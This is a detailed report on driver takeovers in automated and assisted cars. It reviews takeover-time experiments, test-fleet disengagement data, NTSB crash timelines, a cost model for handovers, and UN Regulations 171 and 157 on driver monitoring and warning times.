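A driver who takes over has to notice that something is wrong, look at the road, put their hands and feet back on the controls, work out what is happening, brake or steer, and then steady the car. These steps overlap, because people can reach for the wheel while they are still working out what is happening.

Most experiments replace the first step with a takeover request, such as a tone, an icon or a vibrating seat. Takeover time usually runs from the request to the driver's first deliberate input. Many researchers count an input as deliberate once the steering wheel has turned 2 degrees or the brake pedal has moved 10% of its travel. The time budget is how long the car would take, at its current speed, to reach the obstacle or the limit of what the system can handle.

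Gold and Bengler (2014) timed some of the intermediate steps of a takeover with a time budget of 7 seconds. Drivers first looked at the road after 0.9 seconds and touched the wheel after 1.8 seconds. In a similar experiment with the same budget, described below, drivers started braking after 3.1 seconds and steering after 3.7. Drivers therefore seem to have their hands on the wheel for a second or more before they brake or steer, so a sensor that detects hands can't show that a driver is ready.

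The later steps also account for most of the variation. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025), a review of 100 articles, includes two experiments in which the time drivers needed to get their hands and feet into position hardly changed from one situation to another.

### How long drivers take

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) is the largest collection of takeover times. It has 520 averages from 129 experiments with 4,556 participants. The averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds.

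To separate the causes, Zhang and colleagues fitted a regression to the logarithm of takeover time. The baseline in the following table is a Level 3 car that sounds an alarm in an urgent situation, while the driver is doing a visual task that leaves their hands free and has no other traffic to consider. Each other row changes one condition.

| Condition | Estimated mean takeover time |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 2.15 s |
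| Level 2 instead of Level 3 | 1.62 s |
| No visual task | 1.95 s |
| Other road users to consider | 2.58 s |
| No sound in the request | 2.66 s |
| Device in the driver's hand | 2.71 s |
| Medium urgency (8 to 15 seconds, for example) | 2.75 s |
| Low urgency | 3.43 s |

Because the model uses logarithms, the effects multiply. A handheld device multiplies takeover time by 1.26, and the presence of other road users multiplies it by 1.20, so a driver holding a phone in traffic would take about 2.15 × 1.26 × 1.20 = 3.25 seconds.

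Urgency affects takeover time more than any other factor in the table, which suggests that takeover time depends on how soon drivers are willing to take over as well as how soon they can. Drivers who have more time use it to check their mirrors or adjust their seat. Older drivers react more slowly but may take over promptly out of caution, which could explain why Zhang and colleagues found no consistent effect of age.

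People also take over faster with practice. In experiments that compared a first takeover with a second, the difference was one second. Most of the 129 experiments tested the same people under several conditions, so many of the recorded times come from drivers who had recently practised. The owner of a reliable automated car might go months without an urgent request and then have to respond correctly on the first attempt.

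Crashes depend on the slowest drivers, whose takeover times are hard to infer from averages. Takeover times are skewed, with a few people taking far longer than the rest, and the averages usually leave out anyone who never responded. Liang and colleagues cite an experiment in which older drivers who had been reading took 4.33 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.84. If their times followed a log-normal distribution, a common skewed shape, about 8% of them would have needed more than 7 seconds. The situation wasn't urgent, so some may have taken their time. Zhang and colleagues caution against using their averages to decide how much warning is safe.

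### Fast reactions and good driving

*“Take over!” How long does it take to get the driver back* (Gold, Damböck and colleagues, 2013) showed that a quick takeover can be a poor one. In the experiment, 32 BMW employees sat in a moving simulator that drove itself along a three-lane motorway at 120 km/h. They had been told that the system was flawless and needed no monitoring, and they did a visual search task on a screen. Then the vehicle ahead swerved away to reveal two crashed cars in their lane, and an alarm sounded. Half the participants had 5 seconds before reaching the wreck, and half had 7. Another group met the same obstacle while driving manually, without an alarm.

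| Measure | 5-second budget | 7-second budget |
|---|---|---|
| First deliberate braking | 2.06 s | 3.10 s |
| First deliberate steering | 2.27 s | 3.65 s |
| Peak acceleration after automated driving | 6.8 m/s² | 5.7 m/s² |
| Peak acceleration in manual driving | 2.9 m/s² | 1.8 m/s² |

Drivers with less time reacted faster, but three people in the 5-second group stopped completely without needing to or swerved onto the hard shoulder. Only a few drivers in either group looked over their shoulder before changing lanes, so the others could easily have hit a car in the blind spot.

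Peak acceleration measures how hard a driver brakes or swerves. It was at least twice as high after automated driving as in manual driving, whether drivers had 5 or 7 seconds to respond. Gold and colleagues conclude that takeover quality generally gets worse with less time, but the difference in acceleration between the 5-second and 7-second groups was not significant (p = 0.419). The groups were also small, with 28 people in the automated condition and 13 in the manual one after exclusions. The evidence is stronger for a difference between automated and manual driving than for a difference between 5 and 7 seconds.

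The timings show how much room each budget leaves. A driver at speed v who brakes t seconds into a budget of B seconds can just stop in time by braking at

b = v / [2(B − t)].

At 120 km/h, a driver with the average braking time would have to brake at 5.7 m/s² with the 5-second budget and 4.3 m/s² with the 7-second one. If the car can brake at 8 m/s² at most, the driver has to start braking within 2.9 seconds with the shorter budget, which leaves the average driver 0.9 seconds to spare, and within 4.9 seconds with the longer one, which leaves 1.8. Two more seconds of warning add only about one second of margin because drivers also brake about one second later.

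With larger time budgets, drivers have more of the added time left after they take over. Liang and colleagues report an experiment by Wu and colleagues (2024) in which average takeover times were 2.07, 2.98, 3.47 and 3.08 seconds for budgets of 3, 7, 11 and 15 seconds. With the 15-second budget, drivers took only about 50% longer to take over than with the 3-second budget, and they had nearly 12 seconds left to deal with the situation.

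Liang and colleagues propose that a car should predict how long its driver will need to take over and then add a buffer. They compared the takeover times and recommended time budgets in ten experiments and found an average takeover time of 2.65 seconds and an average buffer of 6 seconds. They suggest that the best buffer may be two to three times the takeover time. However, in eight of the eleven experiments they list, the recommended budget was the longest one tested or longer. The 6 seconds may therefore depend more on which budgets researchers chose to test than on what drivers need.

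They also propose that results improve as the time budget grows, then worsen once it becomes too long, because drivers may treat an early request as a false alarm. This hypothesis is plausible, but they did not fit a curve to data to support it. In one experiment in the review, older participants preferred a budget of 45 seconds to one of 15, which is some evidence against it.

### Steadying the car

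Even after the first input, the driver may not be driving normally. In *Transition to manual*, Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014) measured how long drivers took to return to normal driving on a simulated motorway with a 70 mph speed limit. In one drive, the system switched itself off every six minutes. In another, it switched off when the driver had looked away from the road for 10 seconds. Each time, the participant drove manually for a minute before the system came back on.

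For about the first 10 seconds, drivers made few steering corrections. Then the corrections rose sharply, the car wandered more within its lane, and both measures settled after about 35 to 40 seconds. Merat and colleagues conclude that drivers need around 40 seconds to regain adequate and stable control. At 70 mph, a car covers about 1.25 kilometres in that time.

Drivers can respond to a hazard well before 40 seconds have passed, since Gold's participants could avoid an obstacle within a few seconds. Merat and colleagues had no comparison group that drove manually throughout, so their data show when steering stopped changing, but not when it became as good as ordinary driving. Their evidence also comes from fewer people than the 46 who took part. They report excluding 12 and analysing 37, which adds up to 49, and the degrees of freedom in their main tests of steering and lane position imply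 24 and 20 drivers.

Drivers looked at the road more steadily when the system switched off on schedule, which Merat and colleagues attribute to drivers expecting the switch-off. But in the other drive, the system switched off because the driver was looking elsewhere, so the experiment can't show how much of the difference came from surprise and how much from distraction.

### Takeovers without time pressure

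Many takeovers will be routine, for example before a motorway exit. Eriksson and Stanton (2017) studied takeovers with no imminent danger in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*. In a simulator, 26 people repeatedly handed over and resumed control, both while monitoring the system and while reading a newspaper. Drivers took longer to resume control when reading, and their times varied more.

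Drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take over when monitoring and between 3.17 and 20.99 seconds when reading, according to Jalopnik's *What You Can Do In The 26 Seconds It Takes To Regain*. The slowest time came from someone who had no other task. Participants were told to respond only when they felt it was safe, so 25.7 seconds isn't how long that person would have needed in an emergency. Eriksson, Petermeijer and colleagues report in *Rolling out the red (and green) carpet* that people take a median of 2.1 to 3.5 seconds longer without time pressure, depending on the driver's other task.

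Stanton argues in the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017) that designers should accommodate the full range of response times instead of the mean or median. This is easy for routine handovers, such as before a planned exit, because the car can request the takeover a minute ahead, but much harder when the car has only just detected an obstacle.

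Eriksson, Banks and Stanton (2017), in *Transition to Manual*, repeated the test on British motorways. Twelve drivers in a Tesla with Autopilot engaged took a median of 3.08 seconds to resume control, with a range of 1.21 to 15.41 seconds. The median in the simulator was 4.56 seconds. Real danger may have made the Tesla drivers quicker, but the controls may also have helped. They could press the brake, turn the wheel or push a stalk, while drivers in the simulator had to find a button on a touchscreen. The Tesla drivers had also taken an advanced driving course.

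Eriksson and colleagues report a correlation of 0.97 between road and simulator times, which they treat as strong evidence that simulators are valid. But different people drove in the two tests, and the researchers sorted each set of times from fastest to slowest before correlating them. Two sorted lists with similar shapes will almost always correlate strongly. The result shows that both sets of times have a long tail of slow responses, but not that conditions which slow people down in a simulator do the same on the road. The broader evidence from real roads is also limited, since only five of the 129 experiments that Zhang and colleagues collected used a real car.

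### Test drivers and ordinary drivers

Test drivers take over much faster than the people in most of these experiments. Dixit, Chand and Nair (2016), in *Autonomous Vehicles*, analysed the takeover times that Google and Mercedes-Benz reported to California for September 2014 to November 2015. After a system failure, Google's drivers took control in 0.83 seconds on average (165 cases) and Mercedes-Benz's in 0.84 (487 cases).

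These drivers had training, were watching the road and knew that the system might fail. Mercedes-Benz's drivers had plenty of practice, with nearly one disengagement per mile. Google's drivers had only about one per thousand miles and took over just as fast, so frequent practice is probably not the main reason for their speed, and constant attention seems a better explanation.

These times run from the car's alert until the driver has control. They leave out the time needed to notice a problem that the car has missed, and the time needed to steady the car after taking over. The times vary a good deal even among professionals, and at Mercedes-Benz the standard deviation (0.90 seconds) was larger than the mean.

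Dixit and colleagues found that reaction times rose with the miles a company had driven, and suggested that drivers came to trust the system. Growing trust could slow reactions, but the correlations were only 0.12 and 0.16, so mileage accounts for less than 3% of the variation in reaction times. Changes in staff or in the kinds of failure could also explain such a small trend.

Other test fleets were slower. Liang and colleagues describe a later analysis of 1,143 takeovers at four manufacturers, with averages from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds. They calculate an overall mean of 1.14 seconds and contrast it with the 2.72 seconds that Zhang and colleagues found, as evidence that real cars and simulators give different results. But the comparison is also between professional and ordinary drivers. The ordinary drivers in the British Tesla took about 3 seconds on a real motorway, so the type of driver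 may matter more than whether the car is real, although nobody was hurrying them.

A manufacturer therefore can't use California's disengagement times to predict how quickly its customers would respond. Crash reports have the same problem, because a test driver who takes over in under a second will avoid some crashes that a customer reading a newspaper would not. As a result, the older "automated mode" records show fewer crashes than the system would have had alone.

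### Four crashes, second by second

In the experiments, a clear alarm usually starts the takeover, but the best-documented crashes began differently. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency that investigates major transport accidents, examined the first three of the four crashes below.

In May 2016, a Tesla Model S using Autopilot hit a truck that was turning left across a highway near Williston, Florida, and the car's driver died. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017), Autopilot was on for 37 minutes of the 41-minute trip. In that time, the car detected the driver's hands on the wheel for only 25 seconds and displayed seven reminders to hold it. It gave no warning of the truck, and neither the system nor the driver braked before the car hit the trailer at 74 mph.

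NHTSA concluded in a separate investigation that the driver should have been able to see the truck for at least seven seconds. The car's speed and this viewing time almost exactly match the speed and the longer time budget in Gold's experiment, where drivers began braking after 3.1 seconds on average. Those drivers were responding to an alarm, which the Williston driver did not have.

In March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road at night. An operator sat behind the wheel to supervise the system, but was looking down until about a second before the impact (NTSB, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, 2019).

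| Time | Event | In control |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s before impact | Radar first detects the pedestrian | System |
| 5.2 to 1.5 s before | The software keeps changing its classification of her and predicts no collision | System |
| 1.2 s before | The software recognises the danger but holds back its response for one second, in case of a false alarm | System |
| 0.2 s before | The car begins to slow and sounds an alert | System |
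| 0.02 s before | The operator takes the wheel, which disengages the system | Operator |
| Impact | The car is travelling at 39 mph | Operator |
| 0.7 s after | The operator brakes | Operator |

An alert 0.2 seconds before impact is too late even for someone as fast as Google's test drivers. If the car had sounded the alert at the first detection, a driver who took the average 2.72 seconds to respond could have stopped by braking at about 3.6 m/s², which is hard but well within a car's limits. But sounding an alert for everything the system can't yet classify would produce many false alarms, and drivers might learn to ignore them.

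In March 2018, a Tesla Model X on Autopilot hit the end of a concrete barrier where a motorway divides in Mountain View, California, and its driver died. According to the NTSB's preliminary report (2018), the car was following another vehicle at about 65 mph eight seconds before the crash. It began steering left a second later, and it detected no hands on the wheel during the last six seconds. At four seconds it was no longer following another vehicle, and in the last three it accelerated from 62 to about 71 mph.

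The system was in control throughout and gave no collision warning. It had last reminded the driver to hold the wheel more than 15 minutes earlier. In its final report, *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation and a Crash Attenuator* (2020), the NTSB concluded that a game on the driver's phone had probably distracted him.

Three people died in Tongling, China, in March 2025 when a Xiaomi SU7 hit a concrete barrier at motorway roadworks at night. The only detailed timeline comes from the manufacturer, which published it three days later, so it deserves more caution than the NTSB's findings. Xiaomi's driver assistance system was driving at 116 km/h. About eight minutes before the crash, it had alerted the driver to hold the wheel. At 22:44:24 it warned of an obstacle ahead and began to slow down. One second later the driver took over, braking and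 steering left. The car hit the barrier between one and three seconds after that, and its last recorded speed was about 97 km/h.

The driver reacted much faster than the average in experiments, but the takeover failed because the warning came so late. To stop from 116 km/h at 8 m/s², a driver has to start braking when the obstacle is at least two seconds away at that speed. Even perfect braking from the moment of the takeover would have stopped the car in time only if the longer end of Xiaomi's range is right.

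The next table shows how the two conventions for recording the mode would classify these crashes, if they applied to all four.

| Crash | Warning of the hazard | Driver's first response | Mode at impact | Mode under the 30-second rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Williston | None | None | Automated | Automated |
| Tempe | 0.2 s before | 0.02 s before | Manual | Automated |
| Mountain View | None | None | Automated | Automated |
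| Tongling | About 2 to 4 s before | About 1 to 3 s before | Manual | Automated |

A literal reading would classify the Tempe crash as manual because the operator touched the wheel a fiftieth of a second before impact, but that label is wrong for studying what the system can do. The 30-second rule classifies all four cases better, although it can label a manual crash as automated. Researchers could avoid both errors by recording when control switched between the system and the driver and when the danger began.

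In Williston, Tempe and Mountain View, the takeover failed at its first step because nobody noticed the danger in time. Most experiments skip that step by sounding an alarm. Their timings apply to a system that detects its own limits and warns the driver in time, as a Level 3 system should. They are much less informative about Level 2 cars and supervised test cars, where a person has to spot what the system has missed. In the experiments that Zhang and colleagues compared, leaving out the takeover request made drivers only 0.58 seconds slower. But participants in a simulator expect something to happen, while a driver who has had 37 uneventful minutes may not be looking at the road at all.

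These four crashes show that each failure is possible, but not how common such failures are. The NTSB selects crashes partly because they are severe or involve new technology, and the Tongling crash received wide publicity because three people died. The Tempe sequence also includes specific design decisions, such as the one-second delay, that a company could change without waiting for more crashes.

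### The takeovers that crash records miss

When a takeover succeeds, there is usually no crash to report. Google's early test drives give a rare indication of how many successful takeovers are missing from crash reports. Google reported 69 driver-initiated takeovers that it considered necessary for safety, then simulated what would have happened if the driver had not intervened. Dixit and colleagues report that 13 of the 69 would have ended in a collision.

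Google's cars had nine crashes in the same period, so its drivers appear to have prevented more collisions than the cars had. The figure of 13 prevented collisions is only an estimate, because it comes from Google's own simulations, which depend on assumptions about how other people would have reacted. Researchers can't judge takeovers from crashes alone, because crash records include the collisions that drivers failed to prevent but not the ones they prevented.

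The takeovers that appear in the database are an unusual group. In Favarò and colleagues' table, all six test cars that crashed after a manual disengagement were moving at the time, while most of those that crashed in automated mode were stopped. Two of the six crashes involved a vehicle travelling at right angles to the test car, and none of the automated-mode crashes did. Test drivers seldom see a rear-end collision coming, so comparing the outcomes of the two groups mainly compares different kinds of danger. The same caution applies to the 36 crashes after a disengagement in the San Francisco study.

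The basic facts of a takeover can be uncertain in these records. In October 2014, another vehicle hit a stationary test car belonging to the supplier Delphi. Dixit and colleagues list the car as being in automated mode, while Favarò and colleagues list it as being in manual mode. Larger studies probably contain similar errors, since the two teams disagreed about one of the first crashes on file, when there were few to check.

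Better data would cover every urgent takeover, whether or not a crash followed, including the time available, when the driver looked up and how hard the car braked. Zhang and colleagues ask experimenters to publish each takeover time instead of only the averages, so that others can study the slowest responses. Companies could do the same for driving on real roads, where the cars already record much of this information. Researchers could then calculate how often takeovers fail with two seconds of warning, or with ten, which they cannot currently do from staged hazards or crash reports.

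## Deciding who should drive, and when to hand over

If crashes in the rain are worse when the system drives, it seems natural to have a person drive in the rain. Ren and colleagues reason roughly this way. They want driver and system to complement each other, and they recommend strict laws specifying the roads and times for automated driving. The argument has four premises:

1. The condition worsens crashes more in automated mode than in manual mode.
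2. The system therefore has more injury crashes per mile in that condition than a person would.
3. The person in the car would drive as well as the people in the manual crash records.
4. Changing drivers adds little risk of its own.

### Testing the argument

Nobody has yet established that crash severity differs between automated and manual driving in any particular condition, including rain. Ren and colleagues suggest that few automated crashes happened on wet roads because most drivers choose manual mode in rain or snow. If they are right, the system may drive mainly in light rain while people drive in heavy rain, so comparing their crashes can't show which handles the same weather better.

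Even a real difference in crash severity would not show who should drive, because risk per mile also depends on how often crashes happen. In an invented example where rain worsens automated crashes far more than manual ones, automated driving could still have the lower risk per mile in rain if it crashed much less often.

| | Automated | Manual |
|---|---|---|
| Share of crashes that injure, dry weather | 10% | 15% |
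| Share of crashes that injure, rain | 30% | 20% |
| Crashes per million miles, rain | 2 | 5 |
| Injury crashes per million miles, rain | 0.6 | 1.0 |

Rain multiplies the odds of injury by 3.9 in automated mode and by 1.4 in manual mode, a mode difference of 2.7. A crash in the rain is also more likely to hurt someone in automated mode than in manual mode. But the automated system crashes so much less often that it has 40% fewer injury crashes per mile in the rain than manual driving. A law requiring manual driving in the rain would add 0.4 injury crashes per million miles, even if handovers carried no risk.

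The San Francisco counts could reflect a similar situation. A larger share of the automated crashes caused injury, but automated mode would still have fewer injury crashes per mile if it had less than about 73% as many crashes per mile as manual mode. Ren and colleagues had no mileage data to check this. Waymo does have mileage data for night driving, and according to its figures, a ban on automated driving after dark would have been a mistake for its fleet.

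The premise about the driver is also doubtful. The manual crash records describe trained test drivers who were already driving, whereas the person who takes over may have been looking at a phone. *New Driver Monitoring Requirements for Assisted Driving* (Mütze, 2024), a review for the European Transport Safety Council, cites a study in which drivers with experience of Level 2 systems were almost twice as likely to be distracted with the system on as in manual driving. In another study it cites, people became more likely to handle a phone or take both hands off the wheel the longer they had used such a system.

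Carsten, Perrier and Jamson (2023) also conclude that assistance increases inattention, and that hands-off systems increase it further, in *Driver Attentiveness to the Driving Task During ADAS Use*, a review for the UK's Department for Transport. They aren't sure the hands-off findings apply in Britain, because they come from North America, where drivers are generally more likely to do other things at the wheel. People may also use both the system and their phones on the easiest roads, which would make the system's effect look larger than it is. Still, it would be unwise to assume that a driver who is available to take over is as alert as one who has been driving all along.

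Handovers themselves carry some risk. The simulator experiments show that drivers are unsteady when they first take over. To decide who should drive and when to hand over, we also need to know how many injury crashes a million handovers would cause, which the experiments don't show.

### A decision rule

Suppose a car is approaching a stretch of L miles that either the system or the driver could drive. Let a be the system's injury crashes per mile on that stretch, m the same rate for the driver who is actually available, and r the extra injury crashes per handover. To reduce injury crashes, the person should take over only if

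aL > mL + r.

If the system's rate is no higher than the driver's, this is never true, and the system should keep driving however long the stretch is. If the system's rate is higher, a handover is worthwhile only on stretches longer than

L = r / (a − m).

In an invented example, the system has 0.7 injury crashes per million miles, the driver has 0.5, and handovers cause 1 injury crash per million handovers. Handing over to the driver then lowers the expected number of injury crashes only if the driver goes on to drive more than 1 / (0.7 − 0.5) = 5 miles.

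| Length of stretch | System keeps driving | Person takes over |
|---|---|---|
| 2 miles | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| 5 miles | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 20 miles | 14.0 | 11.0 |

The last two columns give injury crashes per million trips through the stretch. In this example the person is the better driver throughout, yet a handover for a two-mile tunnel or a short rain shower would cause more injury crashes than it prevented.

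If the driver's steering takes 40 seconds to settle after a handover, as in Merat and colleagues' simulator, a car at 70 mph covers about 0.8 miles in that time. The driver would have to crash at about 3.6 times their normal rate over that distance to produce a handover risk of one injury crash per million handovers. If the driver later gives control back to the system, r should also include the risk of that switch.

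The break-even length is very sensitive to the driver's rate. If distraction raises that rate from 0.5 to 0.65, the break-even length grows from 5 miles to 20. At 0.7 or more, no stretch is long enough to justify a handover. With the driver's rate at 0.5, a rushed handover with a risk of 5 per million would raise the break-even length from 5 miles to 25.

Measuring these quantities would take a great deal of driving. To have an even chance of showing that rates of 0.7 and 0.5 differ, researchers would need about 115 million miles in each mode, all in the condition in question. Google's early test cars had driven 2.3 million miles in the two modes combined. To conclude with 95% confidence that the handover risk is below about 1 injury crash per million handovers, researchers would need three million handovers with no resulting injury crashes. The takeover experiments that Zhang and colleagues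 collected had fewer than 5,000 participants.

Rough numbers are sometimes enough to decide who should drive. If Waymo's overall figures are right, a person taking over on the same streets would need a crash rate less than a fifth of the average driver's to do better than the automated system, even if the handover itself added no risk. The comparison could come out differently in conditions that aren't visible in the averages, such as heavy rain or low sun.

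The rule counts every injury crash equally, however severe. Weighting crashes by the harm they do would fix this, but the weighted rates would be even less certain because deaths are so rare.

It also assumes that the system can keep driving. If it can't, because of a fault or a road ahead that it can't handle, the alternative to a handover is an automatic stop. On the 5-mile stretch, a takeover results in 3.5 injury crashes per million trips. Stopping is safer only if it results in fewer, including any that injure whoever has to move the car afterwards.

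Average rates no longer apply in an emergency. A system steering towards an undetected barrier will almost certainly crash within the next hundred metres, so even a clumsy takeover is worth trying. Because the system can't request a takeover for a hazard it hasn't detected, the driver has to be able to override it at any moment, whatever the rule implies for planned handovers.

### Arranging the handover

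The first option Ren and colleagues favour is limiting where the system may run. As an example, they want companies to test automated cars in complex surroundings or at night, where they think the technology is weak. Supervised testing there could be a good way to find weaknesses, but it is nearly the opposite of keeping the system off such roads. For ordinary use, the decision rule supports a limit only where the system's rate per mile exceeds the driver's by enough to outweigh the risk the handover adds.

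A limit also works only if the car can detect when it has reached it. A map can show the car where a motorway exit is, but not when rain is too heavy for its cameras. *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), the UN Economic Commission for Europe's international rule for Level 2 systems, deals with this problem only partly. Manufacturers must declare the system's limits, and the system must "aim to" detect them. If it can't detect one, the manufacturer must convince the approval authority that this doesn't make the system unsafe.

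When limits are known, handovers can be early and planned. Stanton wants drivers to have time to spare, as do Liang and colleagues. In the decision rule, the benefit is a lower r, which makes shorter stretches worth handing over.

Driver monitoring is meant to keep m and r low by making sure the driver is ready to take over. ETSC strongly supports it and wants cars to warn distracted drivers sooner. Carsten and colleagues are not convinced that current monitoring reliably detects inattention, or that British drivers would respond properly to the prompts. A camera can track where the driver is looking, but UNECE acknowledges that such systems can't directly assess whether the driver's mind is on the road. Older systems that check only for hands on the steering wheel are easier to fool. According to Mütze, hanging a weight on it is enough in some cars.

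When the driver and the system act on the controls together, there is no single moment of handover, but the two can work against each other. Ren and colleagues recommend avoiding this conflict but don't specify how. Regulation 171 does it by giving the driver priority. The driver must be able to override the system's steering with no more than 50 newtons of force, about the weight of 5 kilograms. Braking harder than the system also overrides it, and the system may not resume speed control until the driver takes a separate action. In the weighted sum at the start, α jumps to 1 for steering or speed whenever the driver overrides the system. A low threshold makes it easy for the driver to step in, but it also makes it easier to switch off the system's steering by accident, and the crash records contain no data that would identify the best threshold.

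A hands-on design keeps the driver partly involved throughout. Carsten and colleagues argue that having to steer promotes attention, while watching an uneventful road encourages people to look for something else to do. This is a reason to automate less in Level 2 cars, even though hands-off driving has commercial appeal.

The remaining option is to have the car stop itself safely instead of handing over, as driverless taxis must. This avoids slow and failed takeovers. In cars with a driver, an automatic stop is the backup when nobody responds. However, a car that stops in a live lane can be hit from behind. Regulation 171 requires Level 2 cars with certain lane-change features to be able to move to a slower or emergency lane on a highway before stopping, if that is possible and safe.

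Ren and colleagues' other recommendations would reduce the need for handovers. They want roads to send cars information about what parked vehicles and buildings hide from view, and they want cars to combine cameras, radar and laser sensors. They also call for better warnings, and for manufacturers to stop exaggerating what their systems can do. These are all sensible, but none depends on the odds ratios in their study.

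### Warning times and monitoring duties

Two UN regulations cover most of this subject internationally. Regulation 171 applies to Level 2 systems, and Regulation 157 applies to automated lane keeping, in which the system drives and a person must take over when asked. Neither Regulation 171 nor the older rules for assisted steering apply in the United States or Canada.

The original text of Regulation 171, which took effect in September 2024, requires the car to monitor the driver's hands and eyes. The table compares its time limits with those of Regulation 79, the older steering rule, and with the EU's separate rule on distraction warnings, as Mütze describes them.

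| Rule | First warning, at the latest | Stronger warning, at the latest | If the driver still doesn't respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation 79, hands off | 15 s | 30 s | System switches off after another 30 s |
| Regulation 171, hands off | 5 s, or 10 s if the eyes are on the road | 10 s later | Car starts its stopping procedure within another 10 s |
| Regulation 171, eyes away | 5 s | 3 s later | Alert to take control within another 5 s; stopping procedure within 10 s of the stronger warning |
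| EU distraction warning, eyes away | 3.5 s above 50 km/h; 6 s from 20 to 50 km/h | – | – |

Above 10 km/h, Regulation 171 allows a driver to look away for up to 18 seconds before the car starts to stop. At 120 km/h, the car travels 600 metres in that time. Looking back at the road for as little as 0.2 seconds can count as renewed attention, although manufacturers must also deal with drivers who keep glancing away. If a driver's inattention triggers the stopping procedure more than once, the system must become unavailable for the rest of the drive.

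These limits would have mattered in Williston, where the car rarely detected the driver's hands on the wheel. A car that met them would have begun to stop within half a minute whenever the driver ignored its requests. The limits might not have helped in Mountain View, where the car detected no hands on the wheel for the last six seconds. The first hands-on request could have come as late as one second before impact. An eyes-on request might have come earlier, depending on how long the driver had been looking away.

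Since then, the limits on hands-off driving have loosened. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2024) summarises a first set of amendments, which let systems start manoeuvres by themselves and skip hands-on requests. These have been binding since 26 September 2025 (United Nations, 2025). A second set went forward for a vote in June 2026. According to ETSC's *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026), it lets systems start overtaking by themselves, with the driver's hands off the wheel on motorways and on the wheel everywhere else. A further proposal, in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026), would let systems skip hands-on requests at up to 130 km/h on "highway-like" roads. The UN's working party on automated vehicles sent it for a vote in November 2026.

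Regulation 157 has been in force since January 2021, according to the United Nations. Its first version allowed automated driving at up to 60 km/h in a single lane, essentially in traffic jams. A later version allows speeds up to 130 km/h and lane changes, according to *ALKS*, from the Dutch vehicle authority RDW. The regulation, in the copy MarkLines provides, requires the car to hand over control safely and to be able to stop if the driver doesn't respond. The driver must be able to override the system at any time. When the system asks the driver to take over, the car must switch off whatever is playing on its built-in displays.

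Switching off the car's displays is consistent with the takeover experiments, in which people took over more slowly when they were doing visual tasks. But holding a device slowed them more, and switching off the displays doesn't stop a driver from using a phone or reading a newspaper.

In June 2026, the UN's vehicle forum approved its first global rules for cars that need no driver (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). Under the proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), manufacturers must present a documented safety case, test their systems in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, and keep monitoring them after sale. The companion UN regulation can't take effect before 2027, because the United Nations (2026) received the draft on 28 July and countries have six months from the notification to object.

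The European Union exempts fully automated vehicles from monitoring whether a driver is available, which makes sense because they don't need a driver. For automated cars that do need one, it made Regulation 157 compulsory. The UN forum has also adopted international versions of the EU's rules on distraction and drowsiness warnings.

The United States permits hands-off Level 2 systems, such as Cadillac's Super Cruise, and relies more on NHTSA's power to investigate and order recalls after a crash. NHTSA's crash-reporting order sets no warning times. In January 2026, China was drafting a national standard for Level 2 systems and following the UN's work closely, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADAS task force status report to GRVA* (2026).

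### The evidence behind the rules

The requirement to monitor the driver's eyes has the best support, both from studies in which people using assistance looked away more and from crashes like the one in Mountain View. The five-second limit is harder to justify. Mütze says it began as a simplified version of the EU's distraction rule, which allows 3.5 seconds and another 1.5 in exceptional circumstances. A naturalistic study from 2006 found that looking away for more than two seconds at least doubled the risk of a crash or near-crash, and Mütze would prefer a two-second limit.

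The two-second figure doesn't transfer directly to assisted driving. A working Level 2 system keeps the car in its lane and at a set distance while the driver looks away, so a long glance may be less dangerous than in manual driving. The danger comes when the system makes a mistake during the glance, and how often that happens depends on the system. A shorter limit would still give drivers more time to respond, but it would also trigger more warnings, which drivers might learn to ignore.

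Support for hands-off driving is weaker. At an earlier UN meeting, the car industry's representative argued for it and the Netherlands opposed it, fearing that drivers would confuse assistance with automation. Japan said it had no reports of specific safety risks from the technology (GlobalAutoRegs reproduces the minutes). A lack of reports is weak evidence of safety unless someone collects reports systematically, and ETSC complains that the EU has no central agency to monitor crashes involving assisted and automated driving.

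In January 2026, China's representative asked whether there was evidence that the earlier versions of Regulation 171 were safe enough, and whether anyone had evaluated them before amending them again. Norway asked a similar question and worried that hands-off driving and system-initiated manoeuvres would bring Level 2 too close to full automation. The chair of the drafting group replied that the amendments added new uses and were not meant to correct safety problems, which didn't answer the question about evidence. The working party's chair said the working party would welcome safety data from any country.

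Regulation 171 could supply some of that data, because manufacturers must monitor their systems in use. It defines a safety-critical occurrence as a collision, with the system on, that sets off an air bag or similar device or injures someone enough to need medical help. "On" includes standby, so the system may still count as on if the driver brakes just before impact. The definition excludes a crash if the driver switches the system off completely a second before impact, although the US federal 30-second rule would count it. Estimating the risk of a handover requires data on crashes that happen soon after the system is switched off, and on the number of handovers that ended safely.
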